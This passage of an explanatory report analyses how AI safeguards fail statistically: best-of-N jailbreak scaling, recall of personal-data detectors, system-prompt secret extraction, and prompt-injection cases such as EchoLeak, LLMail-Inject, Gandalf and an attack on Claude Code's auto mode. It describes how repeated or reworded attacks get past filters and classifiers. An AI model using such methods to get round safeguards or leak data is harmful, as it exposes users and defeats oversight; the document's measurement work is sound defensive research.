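Their explanation also covers an exception, Llama 3 8B, on which the attack's average failure rate fell faster than any power law as attempts increased. The attack succeeded on every request within the allowed attempts, so there was no group of extremely hard requests to slow the decline.

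The success rate on the first attempt depends mostly on the easy requests, so a single-attempt test gives very little information about the hard ones. The hardest requests mostly determine the success rate after thousands of attempts.

### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turns the Beta model into a forecasting method called SABER. The paper tests SABER on the same 159 HarmBench requests with three attacks: random text changes, a model trained to write text to add to a request, and a model trained to rewrite requests. The targets were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-4.1-mini, and two automated judges decided which responses counted as harmful, giving 12 combinations of attack, target and judge. The attacks had to overcome the models' own refusals, so the results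 do not measure the miss rate of a separate filter.

For each combination, the team collected 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true success rate for up to 1,000 attempts. They then drew 100 of those attempts per request, fitted a and b to the number of successes, and forecast the success rate at 1,000. The main version of SABER starts from the success rate observed at n attempts and extends it to N:

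success at N ≈ 1 − (1 − success at n) × (n/N)^a

The forecasts had a mean error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which takes each request's observed success frequency as its true probability, had a mean error of 12.04 points. It errs on requests with no successes in the sample because it assigns them a success probability of zero. A request with a true success probability of 1 in 500 will usually show no success in 100 attempts, but it has an 86% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts.

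SABER's largest error was about 6 points, for random text changes against GPT-4.1-mini, where it forecast 82.5% and the true figure was 88.6%. It underestimated more often than it overestimated. With 50 attempts per request the mean error rose to 2.3 points, and with 200 it fell to 1.3. The error also stayed fairly low with fewer requests, at 2.9 points when the team used only 40 of the 159.

The same formula can estimate how many attempts an attacker needs. For three combinations, Feng and colleagues used 200 attempts per request to estimate the number needed to succeed on 95% of requests. They estimated 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

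The Beta distribution only approximates the real spread of probabilities. It passed a statistical test of fit in 9 of the 12 combinations, was borderline in one and failed in two. Forecasts for the two combinations that failed the test were still within 2.3 points of the true values, so the exact shape may not matter much for a tenfold extrapolation.

### The ranking of attacks can reverse

On GPT-4.1-mini, the fitted values of a and b imply that the attack that adds trained text to a request succeeds 27% of the time on the first attempt, compared with 15% for random text changes. But random changes had overtaken the trained attack by the 15th attempt, and after 1,000 attempts they had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the trained attack.

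The fitted value of *a* was 0.16 for the trained attack and 0.37 for random changes. The trained attack works very well on some requests and almost never on others, so it gains little from retries. The success rate of random changes varies less across requests. Under Feng and colleagues' formula, a small value of *a* makes risk grow more slowly with more attempts, although they write in one passage that it makes risk grow quickly.

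*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger reversal between two other attacks on Vicuna-7B, an older open model. One attack led by 32 points under the original settings but trailed by 50 when the team gave both the same maximum number of responses. The team also changed how one attack organised its search, so the response limit may not explain the whole reversal.

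A company can make the same mistake if it compares two defences by trying each request only once. The defence with the lower miss rate may fail sooner under repeated attack.

### How far does the power law hold?

SABER's main test stopped at 1,000 attempts, and there is evidence that the power law does not hold exactly beyond the range of a small test. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) attacked open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters with up to 10,000 variations per prompt. An exact power law would have a constant exponent a, but in Biroli's data a rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts.

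Biroli proposes that the logarithm of a prompt's success probability roughly follows a bell curve. This makes extremely hard prompts rarer than in a Beta distribution, so the share of prompts that have not yet succeeded shrinks faster and faster as attempts increase. For two Qwen models, Biroli fitted both distributions to the first 100 attempts and extrapolated to 10,000. The Beta distribution's estimate of the share that had still not succeeded was off by a factor of 1.7 for one model and 1.9 for the other, while the estimate from Biroli's distribution was off by a factor of 1.2 for both.

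Those factors matter less in practice than they seem to. By that stage the attack had succeeded on nearly every prompt, so doubling the share on which it still failed hardly changes the success rate. Most of the experiments also added noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which an ordinary chatbot user cannot do. In a human check on one model, only 14% of the responses flagged by the main judge were actually harmful, although Biroli got similar results with a stricter judge.

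*Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) models how the share of inputs that have not yet failed shrinks over repeated attempts. In this model, the share follows a power law if some inputs have almost no chance of failing. If even the safest input has some minimum chance of failure, an exponential term takes over and the share falls much faster. The paper reports this faster decline for strong attacks on small models, while a stronger GPT model stayed close to the power law.

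Biroli argues that an exponential decline can also come from the size of the test set. In any finite set, one prompt is the hardest to jailbreak, and once the others have been jailbroken, the average follows that prompt's exponential curve. When Biroli used smaller subsets of the prompts, the exponential decline began after fewer attempts, which supports this explanation for those data. The result doesn't rule out a real minimum failure chance in the attacks that Halder and colleagues studied.

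Whichever explanation is right, the share of inputs still blocked fell faster than a fixed power law predicts, so a forecast from early attempts would have overestimated how well the defense would hold up. Such a forecast can also be too pessimistic if some inputs can never get through.

### When retries don't count as new attempts

SABER assumes that each attempt is an independent draw. A filter that gives the same verdict every time breaks this assumption. Feng and colleagues describe an extension for such cases, in which a fraction π of requests have a success probability of exactly zero. The success rate then levels off at 1 − π as the number of attempts grows. For the patchy filter, π is 0.99. A small test may not distinguish a request that never succeeds from one that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, though the two lead to very different forecasts.

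An attacker can get a new decision from a filter by changing the text of a request. Changing the text also helps against models without a separate filter. Hughes and colleagues made 500 attempts per request on GPT-4o and succeeded on 56% of requests when they changed the text randomly, 22 times as many as when they resent the request unchanged. But 100 versions of one request are probably less likely to include one that gets past a filter than 100 independent inputs are. The versions share a meaning and much of their wording, so a filter that recognises one is likely to recognise many of the others.

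Testers can make the opposite mistake and count repeats as new attempts. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had to rerun an experiment in *Depth, Not Breadth* after finding that 100 attempts at temperature 0 amounted to one attempt repeated.

However, a language model acting as a judge does not always give identical text the same verdict. In an experiment in *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), 3% to 7% of verdicts changed when a model judged the same responses again. The protected model can vary too, even at a temperature of 0. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports that 6.3% of responses changed when the same prompts ran again, because the way a server groups requests can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. Retrying identical text can therefore sometimes help an attacker, but the results of repeated attempts are far from independent.

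### Errors by the judge add up too

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^n applies to a judge's mistakes as well as to a filter's. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge wrongly reports success on 1% of responses, and its errors are independent, it would report at least one false success for 39.5% of requests over 50 attempts. In their experiment, they sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 100 times each, without any jailbreak. A keyword check classified every request as a success, while a language model that judged the content classified half as successes.

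High success rates after thousands of attempts are therefore reliable only if the judge is very accurate or a person checks the results. Hughes and colleagues reviewed their successes by hand, but Feng and colleagues relied on automated judges, so some of their successes may be false. But false alarms cannot have been common everywhere in their data. A quarter of the requests to GPT-4.1-mini still had no recorded success after 1,000 attempts with the trained attack, and a judge that wrongly flagged 1% of those responses would have recorded a success for nearly all of those requests.

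### What a ban changes

In the models above, the attacker can also keep trying forever, but a real company can close an account that sends too many harmful requests. Suppose an attacker faces the even filter, with a 1% chance of success per attempt, and each failed attempt has a 5% chance of getting the account banned. Each attempt then has a 1% chance of success and a 4.95% chance of a ban. The attacker succeeds before being banned with probability 1/(1 + 4.95), or about 17%, whereas success would be practically certain with unlimited retries.

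With ten accounts, the chance rises to 84%. Bans therefore work best when new accounts are expensive or hard to open. They are much less effective against someone who copies an input that already gets past a patchy filter, because that person may need only one attempt.

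## How does private data get past filters?

When a filter misses one private item on a form, the harm can be as great as if it had masked nothing. A patient can't replace a leaked diagnosis the way a company can replace a leaked password.

Private data gets out in three main ways. A user may paste it into a chatbot, and the input filter may fail to mask it before it reaches the company that runs the model. The model may reveal part of its context, which is the text it works from, including the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). Or an assistant may follow instructions that an outsider planted in an email or web page and send the data out.

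### How detectors of personal data work

Pattern rules look for text with a known format, such as a 16-digit card number. Many also require a context word nearby, such as "card" or "payment". A checksum, which is a calculation on the digits, then removes most chance matches. Every valid card number passes this test, as does one in ten random numbers. A real card number with a typing error fails it, so the rule misses the number even though it may still be worth masking.

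Passwords and API keys (strings that give a program access to an online service) often have no fixed format, so detectors also measure entropy, roughly how unpredictable the characters are. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) used patterns and then a small classifier, which relied most on entropy and the frequency of digits. It found 34 different API keys, some still in use, in 84 chatbot conversations.

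A named-entity model is a trained classifier that labels each token as part of a name, an address or another type of item, or as none of these. It can find names that no pattern describes. A general language model can do the same job from a written list of what to look for, but more slowly.

*Mind the Gap* (Zafar and Nowaczyk, 2026) compared the three approaches on 100 clean texts and 560 messy ones containing typing errors, abbreviations, missing punctuation or mixed languages. The table shows each detector's recall (the share of items it found) on clean text, then on messy text. Presidio, a widely used open tool, combines patterns with the named-entity model spaCy.

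| Type of item | spaCy | Presidio | Qwen2.5-3B (language model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's name | 97%, 95% | 97%, 95% | 73%, 78% |
| Location | 73%, 46% | 73%, 46% | 94%, 47% |
| US social security number | – | 100%, 100% | 100%, 92% |
| IP address | – | 100%, 100% | 100%, 86% |
| Credit card number | – | 90%, 70% | 100%, 54% |

Patterns worked best on rigid formats. All three detectors missed more than half of the locations in messy text. Qwen often labelled card numbers as social security numbers. That error is harmless if the system masks everything it finds, but some systems block one type and only log another, so a wrong label can let a card number through. Qwen also gave unreadable output for 2.5% of the messy texts, so every item in those texts went undetected.

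These figures probably overstate how well masking works, because a detection counted if it overlapped any part of the item, so half an address could remain visible. The messy texts also came from only 56 templates, so they are less varied than their number suggests.

### Recall by type, language and format

OpenAI's Privacy Filter is an open named-entity model that detects eight types of private data. In *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026) report that the filter found 98% of the private tokens in a large synthetic benchmark. They also built harder tests. One varied whether the text gave a clue to what an item was, such as "my home number is" before a phone number.

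| Type of item | Recall with a clue before it | Recall with no clue |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | 100% | 96% |
| Account number | 100% | 80% |
| Person's name | 99% | 89% |
| Private web or IP address | 94% | 84% |
| Phone number | 92% | 32% |
| Date | 89% | 22% |
| Password or key | 71% | 36% |
| Street address | 41% | 21% |

Some of the misses in the last column are defensible, since a string of digits on its own could be an order number and a date on its own identifies nobody. The low figures for passwords and street addresses are harder to excuse when the preceding words identify the item. Recall also fell when the clue was far from the item, for example when a user gave an account number a code name and revealed the number much later.

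With a clue before each item, recall was 96% in English and between 72% and 82% in 11 other languages, with Turkish, Indonesian and Arabic lowest. The model card's breakdown by type gives 86% overall for what appear to be the same English examples and doesn't explain the difference, so the differences between languages may be more reliable than the recall figures themselves. Some unusual formats also lowered recall, to 63% for items with odd spacing and 67% for numbers written out as words, but recall was 98% for email and web addresses with the punctuation spelled out.

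A detector can improve quickly on unfamiliar text if it is trained on examples. On a set of medical and legal questions, Privacy Filter's recall rose from 80% as released to 96% after training on a tenth of that set's training data. Part of that gain came from learning the set's own rules about what counts as private.

The rules for labeling private data can change a detector's score even when its output stays the same. In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, Hsu and Berlin (2026), of Cisco, tested several detectors of personally identifiable information (PII). They set each threshold so that a detector wrongly flagged a given type in at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations. NVIDIA's detector found 99.5% of IP addresses according to the benchmark's original labels, but 72% according to Hsu and Berlin's. The original labels left out nearly all IP addresses inside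 web links, so the benchmark didn't count it as a miss when the detector failed to find them.

Their own detector did better, though it had the advantage of training on labels made with the same definitions. It found about 97% or more of card, social security and tax numbers in six European languages, but 65% in Hindi and Telugu.

Patterns are weakest on facts that have no format, such as a person's religion or illness. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors on 1,000 synthetic texts in 25 languages. Presidio found 7% of the most sensitive items, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, found 77%. For partial items, such as an initial with a surname or the last four digits of a number, Presidio found 2% and Claude found 84%. Claude's lead may be smaller on real text, since synthetic text tends to state sensitive facts plainly.

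Combining detection methods can catch more private data. *An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection* (2025) reports a recall of 60.5% for patterns plus a language model, 43.7% for a language model alone and 36.2% for named-entity models. An item counted as found only if the detector marked its exact boundaries, which lowers all three figures. The named-entity models also covered fewer types of private data.

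### How misses add up within a document

Recall describes one item, but a document often contains many. If a detector has recall r for each item and its misses are independent, it catches all k items in a document with probability r^k, so

P(at least one item leaks) = 1 − r^k

This is the same arithmetic as for repeated harmful messages, applied within a single page.

| Recall per item | 1 item | 5 items | 20 items | 100 items |
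|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 41% | 88% | nearly 100% |
| 98% | 2% | 10% | 33% | 87% |
| 99% | 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |

A detector with 99% recall therefore leaks at least one item from 18% of documents that contain 20 items. It would need 99.95% recall to keep that figure at 1%. The texts in REDACT average 24 items, so 20 is not extreme, although that average counts a full name and its parts as separate items.

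Misses in the same document are unlikely to be independent, because its items share a language and a layout. Suppose that each document has 20 private items, and that a detector misses all of them in 1% of documents, perhaps because those are badly scanned, and none in the rest. Its recall is 99%, and 1% of documents leak everything. If the same number of misses were spread out so that no document had more than one, recall would still be 99%, but 20% of documents would leak one item each. Both cases average 0.2 leaked items per document, so a company can't predict from recall alone whether it will have many small leaks or a few complete ones.

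Testers can avoid this problem by counting leaks per document or per message. *SurrogateShield* (2026) does so for a tool that masks private data in messages to a chatbot, and reports no leaks in 1,124 queries from its own evaluation set. That is much better than the recall figures above would suggest, but it doesn't show how the tool handles formats missing from the set.

### A rare format barely changes the average

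Suppose that a detector has 99% recall on ordinary items and 20% on one rare format, such as a foreign identity number, which makes up one item in a thousand. Its average recall is

0.999 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.20 = 0.9892

The detector misses 80% of identity numbers in one country's rare format. A test set of 10,000 items would contain only about ten of these numbers, so they lower the average detection rate from 99% to 98.9%, a change too small for most tests to show.

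De Bourcy and colleagues warn that Privacy Filter may miss names that follow conventions rare in its training data. Someone with such a name faces a higher risk of being missed in every document that mentions them, so the filter may fail the same people repeatedly.

An average that gives each type of private data equal weight makes failures on rare types easier to notice. REDACT scored Privacy Filter on a measure that combines recall and precision. The score was 0.51 when every item counted equally and 0.25 when every type did. Some of that drop occurred because the benchmark has 51 types and Privacy Filter has only eight.

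### When the model reveals what it was given

Masking the user's message doesn't protect data that the developer has put in the context. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) placed a random 16-character code in the system prompts of 363 models and told the models never to reveal it. An AI agent guided by a researcher extracted the code from 296 of them, or 82%.

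Each of those models revealed the code at least once, which is enough to expose a secret but doesn't show that they leak on most attempts. The test had no separate filter. The code was also meaningless, so a model might protect a real password differently.

An output filter could search each answer for the code, but an exact search fails if the model alters the code. Developers may also not know what to search for. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) describes credentials that enter an agent's context through plain-language instructions or printed program output, which detectors designed for source code don't cover.

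The security firm Lakera has tested filters against this kind of extraction with Gandalf, an online game where players try to get a password out of a model. In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) analysed 279,675 prompts from 15,448 players in late 2024. Some levels used a search for forbidden strings, a second language model as a checker, or detailed instructions in the system prompt. The last level combined all three, and players reached it only after beating each one separately. Between 2.9% and 6.4% of those who played the last level beat it, depending on the application.

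The defences caught different attacks. When the team sent a sample of prompts to all three, only 14.5% of the attacks failed against every defence. Narrower applications seemed safer. With GPT-4o-mini, players beat an average of 1.5 levels when the model was a general chatbot and 1.0 when it only summarised text. But the general chatbot had the lowest share of winners on the combined level, possibly because only the strongest players got that far in the narrower versions.

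Protection made the models worse for ordinary users even when it blocked nothing, because detailed defensive instructions noticeably shortened answers to harmless questions. The team also simulated closing a session after three blocked messages. This stopped 75% of the attacks that had got past every defence, but it also cut off some legitimate users.

### When planted text sends data out

EchoLeak is a documented case in which a deployed injection filter failed. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email and company files. Researchers at Aim Labs showed in January 2025 that an outsider could use one email to make Copilot send internal data to a server the outsider controlled (Reddy and Gujral, *EchoLeak*, 2025). The user only had to ask Copilot a question that led it to read the email.

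Microsoft's classifier for planted instructions missed this email, which read like an ordinary business request to the recipient. Separate controls on links and web addresses should have kept the data from leaving, but they had gaps too. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025 and reported no known attacks on customers. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

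The same work describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which OpenAI fixed in August 2025. The data left from OpenAI's own servers, so a company monitoring its employees' computers might not have noticed the leak.

EchoLeak shows that such a leak was possible but gives no miss rate. The best evidence on rates comes from LLMail-Inject, a public contest in which participants wrote emails to make an assistant send an unauthorised message. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports 461,640 submissions from 839 people. In the main phase, about 3,000 of 370,724 submissions (less than 1%) succeeded completely. Filters flagged another 21,400 that made the assistant send the message the attacker wanted. The filters therefore caught about 88% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

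The table's first column of figures gives each defence's recall on 25,323 main-phase attacks that made the assistant use its email tool. The other two columns come from the only level where teams had to steal data, which was a profit forecast in another email. The share of winning teams is for GPT-4o-mini.

| Defence | Attacks flagged | Teams that eventually succeeded | Average attempts before a team's first success |
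|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifiers | 60–68% | 60% | 55 |
| Probes that detect a change of task | 76–95% | 44% | 165 |
| LLM judge | 99.4% | 32% | 535 |
| All defences together | – | 17% | – |

The judge flagged 99.4% of the attacks, but almost a third of the teams that tried to beat it succeeded, because each team could submit hundreds of emails. The 99.4% may also overstate the judge's effectiveness, since many of those attacks were aimed at other defences.

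Participants had advantages a real outsider might lack. They knew how the defences worked, received feedback on every attempt and faced no penalty for failure. In a second phase with stronger defences, nobody beat all of them combined on GPT-4o-mini, but that phase left out the level that required stealing data.

### Limits that don't depend on detection

A leak through planted text needs several things to go wrong:

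P(leak) = P(filter misses the instructions) × P(model follows them) × P(data is within reach) × P(data can get out)

Each factor is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. A better filter reduces the first factor, but a company can sometimes reduce one of the last two to zero. For example, if an assistant has no access to payroll records, no email can make it reveal them.

Developers can often keep secrets out of system prompts with little effort. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues advise doing so and enforcing important rules in ordinary software outside the model. For example, a program can store a database key and run approved queries for the model without exposing the key to it.

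Other limits take away something users want. Reddy and Gujral propose keeping email from outsiders apart from internal files, but acknowledge that the assistant might then ignore relevant information. For example, a salesperson could no longer ask it to compare a customer's email with the company's price list. Closing an outbound channel can be simpler. *Trust No AI* (2024) reports that Amazon fixed a leak in its business assistant, Amazon Q, by no longer showing users links. There are few published measurements of these losses, so companies mostly have to judge them case by case.

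Masking has a similar drawback, because the model can't use the masked values. SurrogateShield reduces this problem by replacing private values with realistic substitutes and restoring the originals in the answer. This works well for drafting a letter but not for a question whose answer depends on the real value, such as which tax office serves a given address.

These limits can also fail. Copilot accepted web content only from an approved list of sites, and EchoLeak got data out through a gap in that list. But engineers can find and permanently close such a gap, whereas a classifier has to keep recognising new wordings. Data that the task requires is harder to protect. An assistant that summarises an inbox has to read it, so the only limits left are on where its output can go.

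## What does a test with no failures show?

Suppose a tester sends 520 harmful prompts to a filtered model and gets no harmful answers. The model's failure rate could be zero or too low to show up in 520 prompts. The test can still rule out high failure rates, because a model with a high rate would almost certainly have failed at least once.

### The rule of three

As shown earlier, the chance of no failures in n independent prompts is (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance of failure on each. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set that chance to 5%:

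(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 520 prompts it gives 0.58%, and solving the equation exactly gives 0.57%, or about one failure in 174 prompts. This is an upper bound with 95% confidence, and the true rate may be far lower. The 95% means that a tester who always calculates bounds this way will set them too low in at most 5% of tests. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 0.57%, since that also depends on how plausible higher rates were before the test.

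The same formula gives the chance that an unsafe model passes. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to StrongREJECT, a public set of 313 harmful prompts. A model that fails on one prompt in a thousand would show no failures on a test of that size 73% of the time (0.999^313 ≈ 0.73). Reducing that chance to 5% takes 2,995 prompts, and reducing it to 1% takes 4,603.

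The table gives the chance of seeing no failures for other failure rates and test sizes. The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts.

| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 12% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 81% | 37% | under 0.1% |
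| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 37% |

### The exact bound for any number of failures

The Clopper–Pearson bound extends this reasoning to tests with some failures. If a test of n prompts produces k failures, the upper bound is the rate p at which k or fewer failures would have only a 5% chance:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i prompts out of n. When k is zero, the sum has only one term, (1 − p)^n, which gives the equation behind the rule of three. For 520 prompts, the upper bound is 0.57% with no failures, 0.91% with one, 1.2% with two and 2.0% with five.

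Some papers report a two-sided interval, which also has a lower bound and allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. With no failures, its upper bound is about 3.7/n (0.71% for 520 prompts) instead of 3/n. Two teams with identical results can therefore publish different bounds, both labelled 95%.

Readers can check such bounds only if developers publish the counts. Kaur reviewed nine public safety documents from AI developers and found only one harm rate reported with exact counts of both failures and trials.

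### When is a clean result strong evidence?

An upper bound doesn't say how much a clean result should change anyone's mind. To measure that, Kaur compares two hypotheses, that the model fails at rate p or at half that rate. The likelihood ratio is the chance of a clean result from the safer model divided by its chance from the worse one:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − p/2) / (1 − p)]^n ≈ e^(np/2)

The new odds that the model is the safer one equal the prior odds times this ratio. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way.

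With 520 prompts and p = 1%, the ratio is 13.7, so someone who started at even odds should now be 93% confident that the model is the safer one. If p is 0.1%, the ratio is only 1.3 and confidence rises only to 56%, because either model would probably have passed.

Kaur also finds that, for a test of 520 prompts, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure when p is above about 0.13%.

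| Worse model's failure rate | No failures in 520 | One failure in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.7 times, towards the safer model | 6.8 times, towards the safer model |
| 0.5% | 3.7 times, towards the safer model | 1.8 times, towards the safer model |
| 0.1% | 1.3 times, towards the safer model | 1.5 times, towards the worse model |
| 0.01% | 1.03 times, towards the safer model | 1.95 times, towards the worse model |

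This finding is less surprising than it sounds, because when p is 1% the worse model would produce about five failures. Even one failure is therefore evidence for the safer model, and no failures is stronger evidence. One failure counts against the model, but less strongly than a clean result counts in its favour, only when p is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

How much a test result shows also depends on the question. If a company wants to know whether its model can produce a particular dangerous output at all, one confirmed example is nearly conclusive, but a test with no failures doesn't rule out a rare one.

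The strength of evidence needed depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one, and that before testing, the company considers the model equally likely to be safe or unsafe. In Kaur's framework, the company needs a likelihood ratio of 100. That takes 915 clean prompts if p is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

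### Are safety benchmarks worthless?

Kaur accepts three criticisms of safety benchmarks: small tests give imprecise results, attack success rates are often not comparable between systems, and a model may refuse a request in one wording and answer it in another. But Kaur calls it an overcorrection to conclude that benchmarks are nearly worthless, since a few hundred prompts are enough to test for failures that happen once in a hundred prompts. For failures rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 prompts without a failure can't produce a likelihood ratio of 2, so Kaur advises developers to look for other kinds of evidence instead of building ever larger benchmarks.

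This is a good answer to the complaint about sample size, but a weaker one to the complaint about which prompts a benchmark contains, because the calculations apply only to prompts drawn from the same population as the test. Kaur acknowledges that under distribution shift, a test with no failures puts no limit on the failure rate in use unless the tester can link the test population to the population of prompts in use.

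A skilled search for failures can provide more evidence per trial than a fixed list of prompts. In a hypothetical example from Kaur, a team of testers would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails to break a model, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9, about as much evidence as 4,400 clean prompts when p is 0.1%. But if the team would also break 85% of acceptable models, the ratio is only 0.15/0.1 = 1.5. A high attack success rate therefore doesn't make a test informative by itself. The testers also need to know how often their methods break models that are safe enough to release, which is hard to measure.

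The whole search counts as one trial in this calculation, even if the team sends hundreds of messages, because each message builds on the replies to earlier ones.

### How repeated scenarios shrink the sample

Fixed tests have a similar problem when they contain many versions of the same prompt or run each prompt several times, because such retries are not independent. A standard correction divides the number of trials by the design effect:

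effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the number of trials in each group, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. The effective sample size equals the number of trials when ρ is 0 and falls to the number of groups when ρ is 1. Even weak correlation matters in large groups. With 25 trials per group and ρ = 0.1, the effective sample size is 29% of the number of trials.

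Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced at least one harmful response. The 95% confidence interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. Users receive individual responses, but readers can't calculate the rate per response because the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. That number could be anywhere from 4 to 20.

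### The test of Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run commands on a user's computer. By default, it used to ask the user before taking risky actions. In auto mode, a classifier checks its actions instead, and probes scan the material it reads for planted instructions. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a prompt-injection test by Trajectory Labs, an outside firm that Anthropic hired. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

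For each model, the upper bound on the attack success rate depends on how much the ten runs of a scenario resemble each other.

| Correlation between runs of a scenario | Effective sample size | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (all 720 runs are independent) | 720 | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 379 | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| 1 (only the 72 scenarios are independent) | 72 | 4% |

The two middle rows are approximate, because the design effect is only a rough correction for rare failures. The 4% bound is the safest, since it holds for any pattern of correlation within scenarios. A scenario with success probability p produces no success in ten runs with probability (1 − p)^10, which is never more than 1 − p. Ten runs therefore detect a working attack at least as often as one run would. The test results can't show whether the real bound is closer to 0.4% or 4%, because estimating the correlation requires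 some successful attacks.

Even the 4% figure holds only if the 72 scenarios are a random sample of the attacks that matter. Trajectory Labs had optimised them against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, not against the models in the test. Some of the attacks were still effective, since 19% of runs succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its approval checks off, and 5.8% succeeded with OpenAI's automatic review on.

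The test is also poor evidence that auto mode itself stops injections. With auto mode off and no other safeguards added, the attacks succeeded in 0.09% of runs on average against Anthropic's latest models. If all three models faced all 720 runs, that is two successes in 2,160 runs. If auto mode made no difference and the runs were independent, there would still be about a 13% chance of seeing no successful attacks across the three models.

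On the same page, Anthropic describes other tests in which the classifier did miss harmful actions. In one, it blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands, a miss rate of 11%, though human testers who saw the same commands approved 86% of them. In another, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and the classifier missed 7% after Anthropic had strengthened it. These results are compatible with zero successes in 720 runs because they measured how the classifier handles harmful actions that reach it, whereas an injection must first get the model to attempt one.

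### A targeted attack on the same system

Less than three weeks after Anthropic announced the change, the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who blogs as wunderwuzzi, published an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) reports that a request to summarise a website led the agent to run the attacker's code in 60% to 80% of runs. The sample was small. According to Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the main version of the attack worked in three of five runs, and two forms of another version worked in three and four of five.

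Five runs leave the attack's success rate very uncertain, but they still suggest that successes aren't rare. The two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is 15% to 95% for three successes in five and 28% to 99% for four in five. Even 15% is well above the 4% bound from the Trajectory Labs test.

Both results can be correct because they measure different things. The 4% bound applies to the average success rate over scenarios like the 72 in the test, while Rehberger designed an attack to work and measured how often it did. If attacks succeed 80% of the time in one scenario out of 100 and never in the rest, the average success rate is 0.8%, and a random sample of 72 scenarios has a 48% chance of including none where an attack can succeed.

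Rehberger's attack may not belong to the population that Trajectory Labs sampled. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, first described it as a prompt injection. He later agreed with a reader that it wasn't a classic one, because the model never followed malicious instructions from the website. The attack exploited the environment the agent was working in, so a larger set of ordinary injection scenarios probably wouldn't have revealed it.

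The filter also caused a problem in a few runs, when Claude noticed the harmful program and tried to stop it but auto mode blocked the command. A test that counts only successful injections would miss this kind of failure. *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded that the behaviour is working as designed. Rehberger recommends running the agent in an isolated environment and monitoring it, rather than relying on auto mode.

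### When the judge makes mistakes

All these calculations assume that the judge grades every response correctly. When failures are rare, even a very accurate judge can produce mostly false reports. Suppose ten of a model's 100,000 responses are real failures, and the judge catches all ten but also flags 0.5% of the harmless responses. It then reports about 510 failures, of which about 500 are false. The apparent failure rate is 0.51%, about 50 times the true rate of 0.01%.

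If the tester knows the judge's error rates, a formula can correct for them. Let q be the share of responses that the judge flags, s the share of real failures that it catches, and f its false alarm rate. The flags consist of real failures that it caught and harmless responses that it flagged by mistake:

q = p × s + (1 − p) × f

Solving for the true failure rate p gives

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to correct for errors in medical tests. In the example, it gives (0.0051 − 0.005)/(1 − 0.005), or about 0.0001, which is correct.

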